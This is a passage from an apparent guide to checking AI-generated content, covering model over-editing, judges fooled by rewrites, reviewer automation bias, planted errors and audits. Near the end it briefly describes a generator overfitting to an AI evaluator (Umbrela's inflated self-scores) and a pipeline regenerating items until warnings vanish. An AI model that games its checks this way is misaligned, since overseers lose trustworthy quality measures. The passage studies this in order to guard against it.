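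One bug was an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including new input checks, type conversions and code to handle missing values. Both fixes passed the same five tests. Among the models that fixed this bug on all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues compare each repair with the smallest fix. Let C be the program with the bug, G the smallest fix and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. Then

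excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If a program has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces 2 of them, a repair that replaces 22 has an excess of 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. The average excess over 50 combinations of models and settings was 0.195.

The researchers then added a few words to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The excess fell in all 50 combinations, to an average of 0.131, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Every repair prompt should include such an instruction, since it is short and seems to improve correctness. But about two thirds of the excess remained, so a program still has to enforce the limit.

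A large distance might only mean that the model found a different, equally good fix. To test the measure, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Among pairs where most of the developers had a preference and the measure could be compared with it, the majority judged the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful in 96.9%. One person also examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. A strict limit on the size of an edit will therefore block some good repairs.

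Unnecessary changes can do harm even when the tests pass. GPT-5.5 classified 530 of the most heavily over-edited repairs and labeled about a third as changing the program's outputs or side effects. The programs were short and had artificial bugs, and real faults may need wider changes.

Models over-edit prose as well. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gave 86 essays to three models, along with the expert feedback the human writers had received. The models' versions ended up far from both the original drafts and the writers' own revisions.

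The damage can build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on making complex edits and then reversing them, such as splitting a financial ledger into categories and merging it again. After 20 such steps, the three best models of the time had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code did not help, partly because they still tended to write out whole files instead of making small edits. These tasks were much harder than correcting a figure, and newer models may do better.

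### Altered claims inside a rewrite

A rewrite can also make a wrong change harder to catch. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (November 2026), Kaliutau changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 short passages. One passage described a mineral inclusion with "roughly 1.5 percent water", and the altered version replaced "roughly" with "exactly". A model then rewrote the rest of each altered passage but copied the altered sentence word for word. Four models judged whether each version kept the meaning of the original, and the correct answer was always no.

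The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. The totals vary because some calls did not return a usable answer.

| Judge | Only the claim altered | Surrounding text rewritten too | Rewritten, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
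| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

For passages with usable answers on both versions, the rewrite raised wrong approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM and 60 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. No judge approved a claim on its own and then rejected it in the rewrite.

Sometimes the judge flagged the change but approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected an edit that turned "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" into "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". It then approved the same sentence inside a rewrite and labeled the change minor.

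The checklist required the judge to examine every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to distinguish what is possible from what is necessary. It cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. A team that relies on a model to approve rewrites should use a similar list and measure how many good rewrites the model rejects. Kaliutau did not test this with properly paraphrased passages. The only harmless versions in the test were copies with an added heading, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 when using the checklist.

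The study also used only models as judges, so it doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake. One model wrote all the rewrites, and a review of 24 of them found possible further changes of meaning in 20. Those changes gave the judges more reasons to say no, but a few may have softened the altered claim, so the new wording alone may not explain the whole effect. Five of the eight comparisons didn't meet the study's own standards for missing answers or control items, although no result would change direction whatever the missing answers were.

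Small edits are also easier for a person to review, however these judges behave. After a small edit, a program can highlight "exactly" as the only new word, so the reviewer has one change to check. In Kaliutau's rewrites, the text around the copied sentence typically shared only about 19% of its wording with the original. Highlighting the differences would mark most of the passage, and the reviewer would have to find one false claim among dozens of harmless changes.

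Gemma approved nearly half of the altered claims even when nothing else had changed. A person should therefore approve even small edits to important claims.

### When to stop editing

Rerunning the checks after an edit may produce new warnings, so a pipeline could keep editing for many rounds. Research on correcting machine translations suggests stopping after one round.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, used one model to list the errors in a translation, giving the exact words, type and severity of each, and often a suggested fix. A second model corrected only the listed errors and recorded which error each change addressed. A reviewer can use such a record to spot any change that doesn't address a listed error.

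This procedure raised the average COMET score from 86.4 to 89.9 on text from an online shop translated from English into German. COMET is a program that scores a translation by comparing it with a human one. Most of the gain came from showing the first model similar sentences with good translations. Without those examples, the procedure reached only 86.6, so restricting the edit helped little without a good diagnosis.

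Seven models then checked the corrected translations for remaining errors. They flagged between 5.1% and 31.8% of the same 4,031 segments, so whether a corrected segment is flagged depends heavily on the model. Each model also edited the segments it had flagged. The average score fell for five models, stayed the same for one and rose by 0.14 for the other.

The largest fall was 1.86 points, for GPT OSS 120B, which had flagged only 5.1% of the segments. If the unflagged segments' scores stayed the same, its edits lowered the flagged segments' scores by about 36 points on average. Ordinary rewording would hardly lower scores that much, so some of its output may have been malformed. The other falls were all below one point. No human readers compared the first and second rounds.

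A pipeline can turn these results into a simple stopping rule:

- If the diagnosis lists no real error, leave the item alone.
- If an edit makes a hard check fail, restore the old version and send the item to a person.
- If a soft check raises a new warning after the edit, put the item in the review queue instead of editing it again.

This matches the single retry that worked best in the earlier example of regenerated questions.

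An older comparison also favors making fewer edits. *LangMark* (2025) contains 206,983 machine-translated segments, which professional linguists reviewed and corrected where necessary. In tests on part of the set, GPT-4o left more faulty segments unchanged than some other models did, but it was more often right about the ones it changed. Its edits improved the average score in six of seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the faulty segments but also changed many sound ones, and its versions scored below the unedited translations in all seven languages. Both models date from 2024. The score is also higher for wording closer to the linguists', so a model that makes many valid but different corrections is at a disadvantage.

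### Quality gained for the amount of text changed

Farooq and Kanojia (2026), in *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device*, used a measure that combines the benefit of a correction with its size:

gain-to-edit ratio = change in quality score / share of the text changed

The system translates English into Spanish on a small offline computer. When it has low confidence in a translation, it generates several alternatives and picks the one most similar to the others. The efficiency of a correction is the gain in quality score divided by the share of words changed, so a correction that changes 20% of the words and raises the score by 0.01 has a ratio of 0.05. The median ratio was 0.0053 with 3 alternatives, 0.0023 with 5 and 0.0048 with 10, so generating more alternatives did not make the corrections more efficient.

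With 10 alternatives, the mean ratio was negative (−0.0019) even though the median was positive, so some of the corrections must have lowered quality. Farooq and Kanojia attribute the negative mean to large edits that gained little, but such edits would have ratios just above zero. A team that uses this measure should therefore report how many edits lowered quality, as well as the median.

For generated content, the team can count confirmed repairs instead of using a translation score. Suppose one method fixes 60 of 100 faults and changes 3% of the text, while another fixes 65 and changes 30%. The first fixes 20 faults for each percent of text changed, and the second about 2. The second method fixes five more faults but gives reviewers ten times as much new text to check. It could still be worthwhile if each remaining fault is very harmful, so the ratio can't replace the break-even rule for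 repairs.

### When a small edit is the wrong repair

Every sentence may be correct on its own even if a set of instructions has its steps in the wrong order, or a question tests something other than what the teacher intended. To fix faults like these, the generator has to rewrite the component or the whole item.

An error in reasoning carries into the steps that follow it. Suppose a worked solution multiplies 3 by 14, gets 52 and adds 8 to reach 60. Changing 52 to 42 corrects the first error but leaves the final answer at 60 when it should be 50. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an editor finds the first place where a model's reasoning breaks an instruction and replaces as little text as possible, and the model then rewrites everything after that point. The method was developed for training models, but a pipeline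 that repairs content can follow the same order, keeping the steps before the error, correcting the first wrong step and regenerating the rest.

Small edits become less reliable as more claims depend on the wrong figure. The library passage needed two replacements and a decision about one adverb, which a reviewer can easily follow. If ten sentences depended on the figure, all ten edits would have to succeed, and the pipeline could still miss another dependent sentence. Guo and colleagues' limit for answer repair, at most two replaced stretches covering no more than 20% of the draft, is a reasonable starting point. Beyond that, it is safer to regenerate the paragraph from the correct figure and have the reviewer check every claim against the source, as for a new item.

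## Checking the reviewers and the checks

A queue stops a defect only if a check flags the item and the reviewer then recognizes the fault. The share of all defects that it stops is therefore

share stopped = recall of the check × catch rate of the reviewers

where the catch rate is the share of flagged defects that reviewers recognize, or 1 − m in the earlier cost formula.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often experts notice that an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten points, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI judge's ratings and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to verify from the video. The experts objected to the planted errors 44% of the time and to 10% of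 the ratings that were about right.

If a check has 90% recall and its reviewers catch 44% of the defects it flags, the pipeline stops 0.9 × 0.44, or about 40%, of all defects. Out of 100 defects, the check misses 10 and the reviewers let through about 50 more. Raising the check's recall to 100% would increase the total only to 44%, while raising the reviewers' catch rate to 80% would increase it to 72%.

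The 44% is only an example, because the experts were judging an AI's ratings of videos, not looking for faults in generated text. But it isn't unusually low. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed two thirds of the faulty ones on average.

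Reviewers like these may be worse than no reviewers. If they catch 44% of bad items and wrongly discard 10% of sound ones, then with the earlier costs (C = 100, V = 20 and r = 2), review has the lowest cost only for warnings with a precision between 9% and 22%. Above 22%, automatic rejection costs less.

### Four ways that review fails

Reviewers can err towards releasing too much or discarding too much, and the remedies differ.

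| Failure | What the reviewer does | Defects released | Sound items lost or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving by habit | Dismisses warnings with little checking | More | Fewer |
| Trusting the warning | Confirms warnings with little checking | Fewer | More |
| Taking silence as approval | Skips whatever the check did not mark | More | Little change |
| Missing rare faults | Stops looking for a fault that seldom appears | More | Fewer |

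Fixing one failure can worsen another. For example, telling reviewers that most warnings are false makes them less likely to trust a false warning but more likely to dismiss a correct one.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls approval by habit the rubber-stamp effect. It is easy to mistake for efficiency, because reviewers who check less finish sooner. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the effect on total time with a simple model in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and a missed defect adds 600 minutes of work later. A worker who believes drafts are ten times as reliable as they are spends about 12 minutes less on each one, but the total time per draft, including the later work, rises by 33.5 minutes.

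Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. Human reviewers may react less strongly, but the result is a good reason to tell them the measured precision of each check and not to reward speed alone.

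Trusting the warning and treating the absence of a warning as approval are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) separates errors of commission, in which people accept something wrong from the AI, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice what the AI missed. Dong and colleagues' planted errors included undue criticism, which resembles a false alarm, and undue praise, which resembles a missed fault. The experts objected to 40% of the undue criticism and 51% of the undue praise. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

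### How highlighted warnings change what people do

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct the same machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw suspected errors highlighted based on a trained model's predictions, the translation model's uncertainty, or earlier translators' corrections. The researchers had also inserted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without highlights.

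Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Reviewers may not notice the effect of warnings, so a team should measure whether the warnings help.

The highlights also led some translators to edit more. The Italian group changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, but the Dutch group changed less with highlights (9% to 11%) than without them (14%). To see how much of this the highlights caused, the researchers looked at what the translators without highlights had done to the same words.

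| Source of the highlights | Share edited when visible | Share edited when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, earlier corrections | 37% | 18% |
| Italian, trained model | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% |
| Dutch, earlier corrections | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, trained model | 24% | 28% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% |

In the Italian group, people edited highlighted text about twice as often when they could see the highlight. A team that treated every edit as a confirmed warning would have overestimated precision by about a factor of two. Each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits may explain part of the difference. The result still supports the earlier advice to estimate precision from people who can't see the warnings.

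MIT and the consulting company Accenture ran a larger field experiment, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The participants were 140 of Accenture's research staff (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Each had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, using text from ChatGPT as a starting point. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no highlights, highlights on likely errors and omissions, or highlights on both those and text that was probably correct.

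| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlights also missed more factual errors, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. Highlighting correct text took extra time and brought no visible benefit, so a review screen should mark only suspected faults.

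These results may be better than an ordinary check would achieve, because people had helped prepare the highlights for a tool that was still hypothetical. The researchers also left some errors unmarked to test attention, but the article gives no separate result for them, so we can't tell from it whether highlights draw attention away from other faults. Participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say they had become more aware of AI errors. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* quotes one of the researchers, Gosline, who interprets this as overconfidence.

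### Faults that seldom appear

Psychologists have studied rare faults mostly through visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in images of luggage. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

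How often each type of target appears matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers could miss rare defects in the same way, even in a queue where 40% of the warnings are correct, if most of the defects are missing rounding rules and only one item in a thousand has a wrong drug dose. The effect may be smaller for text, because reading it takes longer than scanning an image.

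Studies give several explanations for why people miss targets in visual search. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to people who stop searching too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some tasks people get so used to pressing the button for "absent" that they press it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attribute misses mainly to mind wandering.

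These explanations suggest two easy precautions. The team can add an undo button so reviewers can take back a decision they made too fast, and it can log the time per decision to see whose dismissals are speeding up. Reviewers can also get faster with practice, so the team should test those who speed up before drawing a conclusion.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to mix items with known answers into the queue. Different items test different failures:

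- A flagged item with a real defect measures the catch rate.
- A sound item with a false warning shows whether reviewers trust warnings too readily.
- An item with a false warning in one place and a real defect in another shows whether they read beyond the marked words.
- A rare but serious defect shows whether they still look for it.

The team can take the defects from items that reviewers have rejected, or restore a fault that a repair removed. Someone should confirm that each defect is clear. Dong and colleagues dropped 8 of their 34 altered ratings because the errors were not valid tests. The program must keep a hidden record of the planted items so that none reaches users. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which items they are.

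A few tests give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 22 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 30% to 58%. It makes sense to combine results from several weeks or several reviewers before acting on them.

Planted errors are less dependable for making people more attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Only one, adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* returns to planted targets but describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

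Planted errors can also test the checks. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. People confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%, but the system found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

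A set of planted errors should therefore include missing steps and missing conditions, as well as wrong statements. People may not share the checks' weakness at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. But if reviewers see only the items a check flags, they can't catch omissions in the items it passes.

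### Second reviewers and random audits

Two reviewers who each catch 44% of defects would together catch 69% (1 − 0.56²) if their mistakes were independent and either could stop an item. They would also stop 19% of the sound items, instead of the 10% that one reviewer would stop. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult defects. If each catches 78% of the easy half of the defects and 10% of the hard half, each still catches 44% overall, but together they catch only 57%.

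Reviewers can all miss the same mistake. The narration in one of Dong and colleagues' videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts first rated the explanation essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. A second reviewer helps with faults like this only if they have different expertise from the first.

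Even a capable second reviewer may rely on the first. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* addresses this with financial bonuses and penalties. Two reviewers score each question independently, and the one with the better review gets a bonus if that review meets a minimum standard. The organizers audit a random 5% to 10% of the approved questions and penalize both reviewers if they find a flaw, so two reviewers who agree to approve everything both risk losing money.

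The bonus has to exceed the extra cost of a careful review divided by the increase in the chance of winning. If care costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort and raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, the bonus must be more than $20.

| | Flat payment | Bonus, audits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

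The second row is better evidence, since reviewers could reach a higher rejection rate just by rejecting sound questions. But the comparison was not randomized. The flat-payment phase covered roughly the first 1,000 questions, so more experienced reviewers or better questions may explain some of the improvement. The paper also describes that phase as having no audits, which makes the phase's audit figure hard to interpret.

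### Judging an item before seeing the warning

A reviewer can also act as their own second opinion by recording a judgment before the warning appears. Dong and colleagues' experts did this, and it seems to have protected them. They objected to only 44% of the planted errors, but they changed their ratings in just 21% of all the cases with a planted error. So in at least 35% of these cases, an expert failed to object to the error but still kept their original rating.

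On the ratings the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. This may partly reflect practice, because no group rated the videos a second time without the AI. The final reference ratings also drew on the AI's comments. With reference ratings based only on the experts' first ratings, the error fell by only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

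The procedure takes more time because the reviewer has to read the whole item without guidance. A team could use it for the most serious kinds of warning and for a random tenth of the rest. The team could also use those first judgments to estimate the warnings' precision, since the warnings would not have influenced them.

### What ordinary review of unflagged items adds

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a review queue with and without extra reading of unflagged cases. The study concerns benefit payments, not generated content. SNAP is a US program that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the benefits if its payment errors reach 6% of the total.

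In the simulation, an AI system flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case documents, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they correct 64% of the traceable errors and none of the others, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, can find either kind, but it takes 10 minutes instead of 5 and succeeds only half the time.

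The next table covers the 26 states and the District of Columbia that start at or above 6%.

| What reviewers read | Brought below 6%, of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Whole cases, those with the highest estimated risk first | 25 |
| AI flags, then unflagged cases by risk | 26 |
| Cases by risk, including the unflagged parts of flagged cases | 27 |

Combining flags with ordinary review of unflagged cases brings seven more jurisdictions below the limit than flags alone. Where both policies meet the target, reviewing whole cases without flags takes about seven times as much work, at the median, as combining flags with ordinary review. The last policy in the table meets the target in every jurisdiction but usually takes more work than the third.

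Under the third policy, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case, so the rest of the case is approved without being checked. If reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%, successes fall from 26 to 24. If the AI detects 60% of errors instead of 80%, successes fall only to 25, because a case that the AI misses entirely can still get an ordinary review. When items are short, it is therefore better for a reviewer to read the whole item and not just the flagged words.

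All of these rates are assumptions. The result for flags alone ranges from 14 to 27 depending on which errors the AI can detect, so a real system could do much better or worse.

A content team can measure how many defects a check misses by reading a random sample of unflagged items, but this stops few of those defects. If a check has 90% recall, a random tenth of the unflagged items contains only 1% of all defects, and reviewers who catch 44% of the defects they read would stop less than half of those. To stop more, the team should read the unflagged items that are most likely to be defective, such as those that passed only after a retry or that cover topics where earlier audits found misses.

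### How reviewers' decisions can mislead a team

Reviewers mark each warning in the queue as right or wrong, which gives the team a running estimate of precision without extra labeling. But they label only flagged items, so the team can't see the defects the checks miss. A team that adjusts a check to reduce complaints about false alarms may not notice that the check has also stopped catching some real defects.

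The earlier invented batch of 10,000 questions had 1,500 warnings, 600 of them correct, and an estimated 340 misses. Suppose the team adds an exception that removes 500 false alarms and 100 correct warnings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correct warnings | 600 | 500 |
| Precision | 40% | 56% |
| Missed defects | 340 | 440 |
| Recall | 64% | 53% |

The queue gets shorter and more accurate, but the extra misses don't appear in it. To catch them, the team should keep every confirmed defect and run each new version of the check on the full set before using it. That test would immediately show the 100 lost warnings. Finding defects that neither version flags still requires the sample of unflagged content described earlier.

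Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate of precision as well. Let p be the true precision, h the reviewers' catch rate and b the share of false warnings that they wrongly confirm. The share of warnings they confirm is

a = ph + (1 − p)b, so p = (a − b) / (h − b)

If 40% of warnings are correct (p), and reviewers confirm 44% of the correct ones (h) and 10% of the wrong ones (b), they confirm only 23.6% of all warnings. The check then seems to be wrong more than three quarters of the time, and a team might switch it off when the larger problem is the review. The team can measure h and b with planted items, so it should test the reviewers before it judges the check by their decisions.

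### When to change a check

| What the evidence shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Warnings are correct, but reviewers misunderstand them | Reword the message |
| False alarms share a cause, such as one question format | Add an exception and rerun the check on confirmed defects |
| False alarms have no common cause, and the check gives a score | Raise the threshold and measure recall again |
| Faults are real but too minor to fix | Lower the severity or only log them |
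| Precision is below the lower limit for review, and no adjustment helps | Retire the check |
| Precision is above the upper limit for review, even at the low end of its interval | Consider automatic rejection |

Under the earlier cost rule, with the same costs and reviewers who miss 20% of defects, the limits are 2.5% and 45%.

Before retiring a check, the team should count the defects that only that check found. In Litvak's test, the AI reviewers together found 22 more errors than the best one alone, so a check with poor precision may still find defects that the others miss. The team also needs enough evidence that real defects are rare among the check's warnings. By the rule of three, it takes about 120 randomly chosen warnings without a real defect to show that precision is below 2.5%. Lijo uses the same calculation to decide when to stop reviewing AI drafts altogether. In the example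 with a 600-minute defect, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85%, and it takes 352 drafts without an error to show that the rate is that low.

Automatic rejection needs careful labels from someone who cannot see the warnings. If reviewers catch nearly everything, the upper limit is close to 90%, and 30 randomly chosen warnings that all prove correct would be just enough. Inattentive reviewers lower that limit, which makes automatic rejection look attractive. Because a lower limit means losing more sound items, the review should be improved first.

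The team should also measure a check's precision separately for each topic and format. Once rejection is automatic, nobody reads the rejected items, so reviewers stop producing labels. Sending a random 5% of these items to a reviewer provides new labels. If too many of the sampled items turn out to be sound, the check's warnings should go to human review again.

### Measuring again after a change of model

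A new checking model may have a different threshold or miss different faults, even with the same prompt. The team can run it on the stored sample of labeled items, both flagged and unflagged, and apply the original sampling weights. This needs no new labels because the sample still represents the generator's output. Planted items can show whether the new model no longer catches a particular fault.

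A new generator requires fresh labels, as does a major change in its prompt or the type of content, because the old items no longer represent what the pipeline produces.

The measurements also become less trustworthy if the generator learns from the check. Dietz and colleagues used an AI evaluator called Umbrela to reorder the results of several search systems, which improved the results by human standards. But when Umbrela scored the reordered results, it gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while their scores from human assessors were between 0.68 and 0.72.

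A pipeline that regenerates items until the warnings disappear has a similar problem, as the earlier example of retries showed. The team therefore needs some human labels that it doesn't use in prompts, retries or training. Whenever the generator changes, the team should send items it would otherwise reject automatically to human review until new labels show that the warnings are still as precise as before.
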